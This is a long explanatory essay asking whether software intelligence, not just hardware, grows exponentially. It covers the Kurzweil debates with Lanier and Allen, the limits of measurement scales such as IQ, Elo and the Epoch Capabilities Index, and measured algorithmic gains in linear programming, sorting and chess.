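# Is there evidence that the intelligence of software grows exponentially, and not only the hardware?

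## What is the dispute about software and hardware growth?

Computer hardware has improved exponentially for most of the history of computing, but technologists have disagreed for decades about whether the intelligence of software has too. The disagreement matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) because some well-known predictions that machines will soon overtake people extend the hardware trend to intelligence.

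Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period, so its doubling time stays the same. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty, while one that starts at 1 and gains 1 every year reaches only 21 after twenty. Exponential growth can also be slow. A savings account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of about 70 years.

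The best-known exponential trend in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, plotted the number of components on chips made since 1959 and correctly predicted that it would double every year for the next decade, from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Strictly, the law covers only the number of components on a chip, but people also use it loosely for the speed and cheapness of computing. Those grew exponentially too. Between 1946 and 2009 the speed of computers doubled about every 1.6 years.

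A few other terms recur in the debate. Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People study growth rates partly in the hope of learning whether takeoff would take months or decades.

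### The step from hardware to intelligence

In its simplest form the argument at issue runs:

1. Computer hardware grows exponentially.
2. The intelligence of machines grows along with their hardware.
3. So machine intelligence will soon pass human intelligence and, because it keeps doubling, will race far ahead.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil is the writer most closely associated with this view. His law of accelerating returns holds that information technologies improve exponentially over the long run, even though each one eventually reaches a limit. *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes the mechanism as a chain of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly, then fast, then levels off, and engineers look for a successor because the limit is approaching. By his count, computing had gone through five such technologies in a century, from electromechanical calculators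 to integrated circuits.

In an interview with the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity (2006), Kurzweil put the doubling time of information technology at one year and forecast a billionfold gain in 25 years. Yearly doubling would give a gain of only about 34 million times. A billionfold gain requires the doubling time to shrink, and Kurzweil believed it would. He wrote of "exponential growth in the rate of exponential growth" in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). He expected the singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, around 2045.

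Step 2 does not follow from step 1. A faster chip finishes the same program sooner, but a pocket calculator that ran a million times faster would still only do arithmetic. For step 2 to hold, either programmers must keep finding better methods at an exponential pace, or the methods they already have must turn each increase in compute into a matching increase in intelligence. Both are claims about software, and a graph of chip components supports neither. Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, objected early on that faster chips need not become smarter. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil replied with the example of a spoken conversation he had recently held with a German speaker through a program that translated both sides, which had not been feasible a few years before.

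### Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, gave the fullest early statement of the objection in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He attacked a set of beliefs that he thought common among leading technologists, including the belief that Moore's law would speed up gains in the quality of information systems as well as their quantity. He saw software getting slower and more bloated as processors got faster, a pattern he called a "reverse Moore's Law".

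Lanier's example was a laptop program that indexed his files for searching. In about 1990 the indexing took an hour. In 2000, on a machine far better in every respect, it ran overnight. He gave several causes. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carried data off the disks. Large programs accumulate old code that nobody dares to change, and small incompatibilities between their parts make them break easily. The most general cause was that doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. A program that compares every file with every other does four times the work when the number of files doubles, so it takes twice as long even on a machine twice as fast.

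The laptop itself proves little, since the newer machine was doing a bigger job. But the mathematical point carries over to intelligence. Suppose a chess program examines every possible continuation, and each further turn it looks ahead multiplies the positions by about 30. If its hardware doubles in speed every year, the program gains one extra turn of foresight roughly every five years. The hardware grows exponentially and the foresight grows in a straight line. Commercial software has shown a similar pattern: according to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), suppliers have tended to use exponentially more storage and processor time to get linearly more performance. (Some of that was surely a choice, made because the extra capacity was cheap.)

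Lanier granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, and he did not argue that software could never catch up. But he saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He also argued that before computers can design their own successors, somebody has to write the software that starts the process, and he thought people had shown no sign of being able to. His *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) adds that Kurzweil might be choosing data points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier noted that a pessimist could do the same with space exploration by starting with Sputnik and Apollo and ending with the failed Mars missions.

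Kurzweil replied the next year and conceded that enough hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, but he denied that software was standing still. In 1985, he wrote, $5,000 bought a speech recognition package with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. In 2001, $50 bought one with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, which needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The improvement is large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better recognition methods from that of faster computers. Even if hardware doubled only every two years, it improved about 250-fold over those 16 years.

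Kurzweil also estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, far more slowly than the price-performance of processors, which doubled about every year. He based the software estimate on his own experience that teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had done in a year or more 25 years earlier. This roughly fits his estimate. A dozen people working for a year put in 144 person-months and four people working for three months put in 12, and a twelvefold gain over 25 years means a doubling time of about seven years. But this is one developer's recollection of his own projects, and it measures how much programmers get done rather than how intelligent their programs are.

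### The complexity brake

The dispute resumed in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's answer. Allen and Greaves wrote that laws like Kurzweil's "will work until they don't", and that much of their exponential shape comes from assuming a constant supply of more powerful computers. They thought that running existing software faster would not be enough. Someone would have to write smarter software, which would first require a scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition.

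AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by a research group that studies the future of AI, breaks the case into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain requires most of the same understanding, because a scan is of little use unless we know how the scanned parts behave. AI research, the route from scratch, looked far from success and did not seem to be improving exponentially.

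The "complexity brake" slowed all of these routes. As scientists study a natural system in more depth, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and their theories become more complicated, so each advance makes the next one harder. Allen and Greaves added, in a passage reprinted on the web page *Existential risk from AI*, that scientific advances are "often irregular", with flashes of insight between long stretches of slow laboratory work. If they were right, scientific understanding would fall behind any smooth exponential curve, however fast chips became.

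Kurzweil (2011) answered within days in *Kurzweil Responds*, complaining that he had written a whole book to deal with such criticisms, including the old one that "software is stuck in the mud". To the objection that trends work until they don't, he replied that Allen had confused a single technology with the longer trend, which continued when vacuum tubes stopped shrinking because transistors took over. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. The analogy shows that a whole can behave regularly when its parts do not, but it gives no reason to think that machine intelligence behaves this way. Kurzweil described the regular curves he had in mind as "basic measures of price-performance and capacity".

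His reply to the complexity brake was stronger. The genome contains the brain's design and, with its repetitions removed, comes to only tens of millions of bytes. The brain's 100 trillion or so connections must therefore come largely from repeating a modest number of patterns, which engineers could learn without tracing every circuit. This limits how much there is to discover, but discovery could still be slow because a short program can take a very long time to find.

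On software, Kurzweil cited a 2010 report by White House science advisers, which described an enormous speed-up in linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources. The advisers also wrote that algorithms for speech recognition, translation and chess had "evolved remarkably". Kurzweil's quotation left out a later sentence, recorded in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011), in which they called that improvement "difficult to quantify". Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist who believed that algorithms had outpaced Moore's law, also acknowledged that progress is harder to measure in tasks that are not numerical, as quoted in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011).

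Neither side had measured how the intelligence of software changed over time with the hardware held constant, which would have settled the dispute. Kurzweil had long series of measurements for hardware but only scattered examples for software. Allen and Greaves gave a plausible explanation of why science slows down, but no numbers. AI Impacts judged that readers could not tell from their qualitative argument whether progress would be too slow to reach human-level AI by a particular date, and asked for comparable measures of progress in AI and in brain science.

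Later events weakened the sceptical claim that AI would first require a detailed theory of human cognition. Developers built AI from scratch by training large models on data, and those models learned to converse and write programs without such a theory. This does not show whether the gains were exponential, or how much of them came simply from using more compute. Kurzweil himself later described progress in a way that fits poorly with step 2. When the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) asked him for evidence of exponential AI, he answered that AI advances by levels, that each level takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity, and that "we can expect to add levels linearly". Kelly concluded that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially.

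### Four questions inside the word "software"

The dispute is partly about what "software" means. In AI, it includes algorithms, training data and training methods. Software progress is any improvement in these that gives the same ability for less compute, or more ability for the same compute. People who argue about whether software improves exponentially may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A translation program can illustrate the four meanings.

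One kind of software progress is reaching the same performance with less compute. For example, this year's program might translate exactly as well as last year's with half the compute. Researchers measure this by fixing the task and the score and recording how much compute the best method needs each year. Compute has a natural unit, so a halving time is meaningful. The linear programming result is evidence of this kind of progress, for one narrow task. The compute needed could keep halving for decades without any program translating a poem that all earlier ones failed to translate.

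Software can be said to grow more intelligent when ability at the frontier rises, for example when the best translation program in the world gets better. This can happen without any software progress if a company spends ten times as much on hardware and changes nothing else. Evidence of exponential software growth in this sense has to include a scale of ability on which "twice as good" means something, and an account of how much compute went into each system.

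Software could also grow more intelligent by becoming broader, as when a program that translates learns to write code and plan a journey. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, notes that Kurzweil counted a system as narrow even when it matched or beat people at its particular task, so a high score on one task does not show broad ability. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued against Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that machines may pass people gradually, in one dimension of intelligence after another. Only results on many different tasks, including some that the developers did not prepare for, can show whether software is becoming broader in this way.

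If the compute needed for a given translation halves every year, the improvement is exponential and its rate is steady. If the halving takes twelve months, then nine, then six, the rate itself is rising, as the more dramatic takeoff stories require. Some sceptics expect the rate to fall. Naam argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that there will be no takeoff if each gain in intelligence is harder to design than the last. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a record long enough to show changes in the doubling time, and some evidence of what causes them. Even if Kurzweil is right that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, this does not support his case for a rising rate, because a constant doubling time means the rate is steady.

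## Can intelligence be measured well enough to call its growth exponential?

A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity that can double, as compute can. It is less clear whether intelligence can double, and that depends on the kind of scale people use to measure it.

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the comparisons their numbers allow. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. An interval scale also has equal steps. In Celsius, the gap between 10°C and 20°C is the same size as the gap between 20°C and 30°C. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" has a meaning. Length, weight and temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, are all measured on ratio scales.

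Suppose a tank of water is at 10°C, then at 20°C, 40°C and 80°C over the next three hours. The Celsius reading doubles every hour, but the same temperatures are 50, 68, 104 and 176 in Fahrenheit and about 283, 293, 313 and 353 in kelvins, which don't double. The doubling depends on where the Celsius scale puts its zero. The hourly rises double on any of these scales. They are 10, 20 and 40 degrees in Celsius and 18, 36 and 72 in Fahrenheit. An interval scale, such as Celsius, can therefore show that growth is speeding up, but only a ratio scale, such as kelvin, can show that the quantity itself grows by a constant factor. An ordinal scale can't show even that growth is speeding up, because its values can be relabelled in any way that keeps their order, which can turn a straight line into any rising curve.

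### IQ scores and chess ratings

IQ is the most familiar measure of intelligence, and it is not a ratio scale. In the classical method, testers rank people by their raw scores and convert each rank into a position on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98% gets 130. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. In *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, Gregory Lewis (2026) points out that an IQ of 150 does not make a person 50% smarter than average. If testers had set the average at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, the same logic would make someone who scored 3 infinitely smarter than average.

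The equal steps on the IQ scale are a convention too. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because testers chose to fit scores to a bell curve, and nobody has shown that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. IQ scores also wouldn't show growth that everyone shared, because if the whole population became far better at reasoning and testers ranked people again, the average would still be 100.

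Chess has a better scale. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected score of a player rated A against a player rated B:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A 400-point lead raises the expected score to 10/11, or expected odds of 10 to 1, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points a year while its opponent stays at 2000.

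| Year | Program's rating | Expected odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 2400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 2800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 3200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games, but they show different patterns of growth. The rating rises in a straight line, while the odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 14 months. The expected score rises quickly and then flattens, as if progress had nearly stopped.

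The odds of winning do belong to a ratio scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, from which Elo ratings derive, every player has a strength, and a player's chance of winning is their strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. A strength of zero means losing to everybody, and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against every opponent. An Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength. The program in the table therefore improved exponentially if "good at chess" means the odds of winning.

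That proviso matters even in chess. If the two players at 10 to 1 switch to best-of-three matches, the stronger player wins about 42 matches for every one lost, ignoring draws, although neither plays any better. The odds depend on both the difference in skill and how reliably the contest rewards the better player. Lewis gives another example: the best chess engines never lose to people, however many games they play, yet few would call them infinitely better at chess. Much of their advantage comes from never making a clear mistake.

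### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

AI models are mostly tested with questions rather than against opponents, and are usually scored by the percentage they answer correctly. This score cannot exceed 100, and what an increase means depends on which questions the designers included. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka Vaintrob, 2026) uses the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad gain in mathematical ability or one new skill that solves 60 similar problems.

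Educational testers use item response theory to handle a related problem, comparing students who took different exams. The theory treats a question rather like a chess opponent. The gap between a student's ability and the question's difficulty determines the chance of a correct answer. The common two-parameter version also gives each question a discrimination, which controls how steeply that chance rises with ability. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) explains that the ability estimates are comparable even between people who answered different questions, if certain assumptions hold. For instance, more ability must always raise the chance of a correct answer, and a student's answers must be independent of each other once ability is taken into account.

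The research group Epoch AI applies this method to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index treats each benchmark as if it were a single question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and e is about 2.718. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

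Researchers don't know these capabilities, difficulties or slopes beforehand. They have only a table of scores with many gaps, and they use a computer to search for the values that together best reproduce the scores. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks by minimising the squared errors. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each number.

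An example with two models and two benchmarks shows how the stitching works. In it, both slopes are 1 and benchmark X has a difficulty of 1.

1. Model A scores 50% on X, so its capability is also 1.
2. Model A scores 27% on benchmark Y. The formula gives 27% to a model one unit below the difficulty, so Y has a difficulty of 2.
3. Model B has never taken X, but it scores 73% on Y. That puts it one unit above Y, at 3.
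4. Model B is therefore two units above X and should score about 88% there.

With hundreds of models, no set of values reproduces every score exactly, so the computer finds the closest fit and estimates the slopes at the same time.

Model B has a capability of 3 and model A has 1, but B is not three times as capable, because the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. If the difficulty of X were set at 101, model A would come out at 101 and model B at 103, and every predicted score would stay the same, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also changes no prediction. This holds for item response theory in general. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) states that an ability scale "has no intrinsic origin or unit".

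Epoch AI fixes its scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Ho and colleagues had instead set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark. On their scale, GPT-5's score of 2.65 is 66% higher than GPT-4's 1.60. In the table published with Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5's score of 150 is 19% higher than GPT-4's 125.8, so neither percentage measures how much more capable GPT-5 is.

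### Lewis's case against a capability axis

Epoch AI describes the index as an interval scale, which, like Celsius, can have an arbitrary zero and unit. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" whether a model goes from 100 to 110 or from 140 to 150. Lewis disagrees, arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning one on which equal distances represent equal improvements.

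His first reason is the choice of link function, the curve that turns a gap between capability and difficulty into a score. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each about one unit. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first step would be about three times as large as the last. Ho and colleagues found that both curves fitted the data equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, so they had no reason in the data to prefer one set of steps to the other.

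The freedom is wider than this comparison suggests. If we define a new capability K as e raised to the power C, and replace C in the formula with the natural logarithm of K, a model series that rose in a straight line on C rises exponentially on K. Both versions of the formula predict the same scores, so no benchmark result could support one description over the other.

One reader commented under Lewis's essay that linear progress on the index simply is exponential improvement, as it is for Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths. There is something to this, since each extra point does multiply the odds of success. But in chess 100 points multiply the odds by the same factor against everybody. On the index, 10 points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, because the slopes differ. A steady rise in the index would mean exponential growth in the odds on both benchmarks,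 at two very different rates, and there would be no single growth rate to call the growth of capability. (Benchmarks with identical slopes would remove this difficulty, but real ones don't have them.)

Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem. Index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of either looks much the same. He worries more that people design benchmarks around current models. A test that all the leading models pass, or all fail, is of little use, so designers look for tasks that separate the current models, and the benchmarks change as the models do. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to ever smaller differences, scores could keep climbing at the old pace.

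Item response theory can in principle distinguish these cases, because it estimates each benchmark's sensitivity as a slope. But this works only if the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Lewis finds that assumption dubious, and without it the data determine only the order of the models. He also found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. He calls this far from conclusive, since the index may have corrected for the change properly. Adding more benchmarks may not help much either. Vaintrob suspects they share so many biases that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might be worth only three independent observations.

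Ho and colleagues found that, on the index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was nearly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had been less impressed by the later jump. They suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that jump feel smaller, or that sparse data on early models had distorted their estimates. Lewis thinks the sizes of the gaps are artefacts of the modelling assumptions. Nobody has an independent measure that could settle who is right.

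Lewis's remaining objection would apply even if the statistics were flawless. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, their odds of a correct answer are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3. The ratio of the odds is 2.25, but nobody would conclude that the first student is 2.25 times better at maths. Lewis compares this with sport. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a stopwatch measures speed directly. Speed also helps a footballer, but running twice as fast does not make a footballer twice as good. In roughly the same way, a model can double its benchmark score without becoming twice as intelligent.

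An estimate of a model's ability depends on a theory of what ability is. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) notes that two models with the same number of correct answers can get different ability estimates if the questions they miss differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply they separate stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of Lewis's objections, this one is the most damaging to claims about exponential intelligence, because a better curve or more scores would not answer it.

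### What an index can still show

Defenders of the index can accept much of this and still find the index useful. It ranks models in an order that broadly matches what users report. It also predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fit by Ho and colleagues explained on average 81% of the variation. Lewis agrees that a higher score is evidence of a better model. He also allows that people can roughly compare the sizes of some gaps. For example, although democracy has no unit, the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland.

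The index may also reveal changes in trend. According to Epoch AI, the absolute slope of the index over time is meaningless, but a relative change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. If the yearly gain rises from 8 points to 16, it has doubled, and shifting or rescaling the axis doesn't change that.

Evidence of a sudden change in growth depends even less on the choice of scale. Suppose the true scale of capability is a smoothly stretched version of the index. The stretching is almost the same just before and just after the change, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two slopes. But stretching alone could produce a gradual speed-up over many years. The index is therefore better for detecting a sharp acceleration, such as the one Epoch AI dates to April 2024, than for showing that growth has been exponential all along.

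Sharp changes in the index can also mislead. When Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling in the rate of progress, their method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so they recommend combining the method with other evidence. The index could also bend because the benchmarks changed abruptly, which would not cancel out as smooth stretching does. Lewis observes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024, at about the same time as a wave of new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning.

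### Measuring resources instead

In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to measure AI ability on a scale with a true zero. He generates sequences for a model to continue and rates each by the complexity of the pattern behind it. The difficulty in bits is roughly the length of the pattern's shortest description plus the logarithm of the number of steps needed to run it. Each extra bit doubles the search that a systematic solver might need. He tested twelve language models, and their abilities in bits correlated at 0.76 with their ECI values.

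Bits are a ratio scale, so they have the true zero that a claim of exponential growth requires. But the claim is still ambiguous unless it names the quantity that doubles. If one model can solve 20-bit puzzles and another can solve 40-bit puzzles, the second has twice the ability in bits, but its puzzles could require about a million times as much search. Steady progress in bits is therefore exponential progress in search effort, which also has a true zero.

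The ambiguity goes away if researchers fix a test score and measure the compute needed to reach it, instead of measuring intelligence. Zero FLOP means no calculation, so ratios between amounts of compute are meaningful. If the compute needed to score 70% on a test falls to a quarter in two years, it has halved every year on average. Researchers don't have to decide how much better 70% is than 60%, because the old and new programs have the same score.

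Even the ECI can serve as the fixed point for comparing training compute. If two models have the same ECI score, shifting, rescaling or stretching the index gives both the same new score and doesn't change the ratio of their training compute. But few models match exactly, so researchers usually have to estimate how much compute would have closed the gap, and that estimate depends on how the index is spaced.

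Working time and money also have true zeros. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses working time when it rates models by how long skilled people take to do the tasks the models can complete. Lewis thinks economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, since what people will pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement. But prices depend on competition and on how well buyers know how to use a model, whereas the compute needed to reach a fixed score is closer to a property of the software.

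This approach can show that software progress is exponential in the strict sense for a particular task and score, though the rate may differ for another task or a higher score. It does not measure how much more the best systems can do. If a program matches last year's best on a tenth of the compute, its developers could use the freed compute for a larger version. Researchers would then say that version has ten times the effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better software. Lewis points out that ten times the effective compute need not make a model ten times as capable. Measuring how much more capable it is still requires some scale of ability. The method also cannot calculate a reduction in compute for a task that earlier methods could not have done with any amount of compute, so it is least useful where software becomes able to do something entirely new.

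## Did conventional software improve exponentially?

Conventional programs, whose rules people write by hand, suit this kind of measurement well. A program that finds the shortest route between two towns must give the same answer whichever algorithm (step-by-step procedure) it uses, so a better algorithm only reduces the work. Researchers have records of such reductions going back to the 1940s.

### Linear programming and the 43-million-fold speed-up

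The most famous case is linear programming, which Kurzweil cited against Allen. A factory manager might use it to find the most profitable mix of products, given limited machine hours and raw materials. Real models can have millions of variables.

Researchers measure the gain from software by running an old program and a new one on the same computer, and the gain from hardware by running the same program on an old computer and a new one. If the new program is 10 times faster and the new computer is 5 times faster, the two together are about 50 times faster.

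The White House advisers took their figure from Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. According to the passage reprinted in *algorithms vs moores law* (2015), he observed that one production planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

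The 82-year running time is an estimate. Conference slides from the optimisation software company Gurobi (2017) appear to contain the original measurement. The model had 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, and three versions of a solver called CPLEX ran it on the same Pentium 4 computer.

| Version of CPLEX | Time to solve | Speed-up since 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
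| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

A computer 1,000 times slower would have needed 29,800 days, or about 82 years. On this model, the software doubled in speed roughly once a year, both before and after 1997. That is consistent with exponential growth, though three points are weak evidence for the shape of a curve.

It was also an unusually favourable model. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reported average speedups across a set of test models between 1988 and 2004 of 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The algorithmic gain is a thirteenth of Grötschel's, but it still means a doubling about every 16 months, slightly faster than the hardware. Bixby ran three algorithms on each model and counted only the fastest, and he accepted that others might dispute this choice.

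The pace was much slower before and after those years. The basic form of the algorithms hardly changed between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, and Bixby recalls that by then people in the field thought there was little left to improve. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a new method that led to a family of "barrier" algorithms and revived work on the older ones. Gurobi's slides report little progress in linear programming algorithms after 2004. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) puts the average algorithmic gain in linear programming over those two decades at about ninefold, or one doubling every six years. For problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers, the gain was about 50-fold. These averages understate progress because they leave out models that the old solvers could not finish, but the doubling time clearly did not stay constant.

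### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

Suppose a librarian wants a computer to put n titles in alphabetical order. A simple program compares every title with every other, which takes about n² steps. A faster program, merge sort, sorts small piles and merges them into larger ones, which takes about n log n steps, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before reaching 1. The last column below shows how long hardware that doubles in speed every two years would take to match that speedup.

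| Titles (n) | n² steps | n log n steps | Gain | Equivalent hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 1 million | 10 thousand | 100 | 13 years |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 million | 50,000 | 31 years |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | 30 billion | 33 million | 50 years |

The same idea gives a small library the equivalent of 13 years of hardware progress and an enormous one the equivalent of 50 years, so no single figure describes how much sorting improved. Programmers also cannot repeat this gain, because mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts by comparing items needs on the order of n log n steps.

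Poisson's equation is a similar case from physics. Engineers solve it to find, for example, the electric field around a set of charges. They divide space into a grid and calculate a value at each point. According to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016), algorithms and chips each delivered about 24 doublings over the same period on a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 points. Algorithms contributed more than chips on finer grids, and the gap grows without limit as the number of points increases.

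Sherry and Thompson (2021) made the broadest survey of such gains in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They went through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the different methods for one problem. They included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the right answer, and counted an improvement only if it slowed the growth in the number of steps with n in the worst case. For 110 families, they compared the average yearly gain with the growth in processor performance.

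| Problem size (n) | Median gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because the first algorithm took exponential time and a later one did not. One example is arranging records in a search tree so that lookups are as quick as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found one that takes about n² steps for n records, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n log n, which is still the fastest exact method known.

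These yearly percentages can give a false impression of steady growth. If an algorithm became 1,000 times faster in 1971 and then stayed the same for 50 years, its average gain would be about 15% a year, even though it didn't improve by 15% in any year. Sherry and Thompson found that hardware improved smoothly while algorithms improved in large, infrequent steps, with an average of 1.44 improvements per family after the first algorithm. Researchers improved 34% of the families already known in the 1970s but a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit or because researchers had used up the easy ideas.

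Improvements on 113 unrelated problems don't add up to one general gain, because a better way to build search trees doesn't help with route-finding. In hardware, many separate inventions together produced the smooth curve of Moore's law, and a faster chip speeds up nearly every program.

Counting steps instead of timing programs can mislead, because a new algorithm might take fewer steps only on problems larger than any that people actually have. Sherry and Thompson checked 65% of the families and found that this was not generally the case. Their focus on speed and exact answers is a larger limitation. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (2025) reports that nearly 80% of families have seen no comparable improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. On the other hand, *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) notes that algorithms that accept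 a nearly right answer can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger than exact ones.

### Chess programs and compilers

Progress looks smoother in some of the evidence. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected data on logic solvers, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small increments. Grace mostly looked at the performance of working programs, which benefit from many small refinements that Sherry and Thompson's count of worst-case steps leaves out, so the two findings don't really conflict.

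She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because people publish more about problems that are improving quickly. The same bias may affect later reviews. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a typical rate equivalent to doubling compute every one to two years, but adds that some fields have stagnated.

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Grace estimated how many of those points came from faster hardware and credited the rest to better software. The split was about even, but the hardware estimates were very noisy. One estimate was that a sixfold increase in speed added about 200 points for programs rated between 1400 and 2000, and fewer for stronger ones. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points for each doubling of processor speed. By that rule, a gain of 25 points a year from software matched the effect of doubling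 processor speed every 2.4 years.

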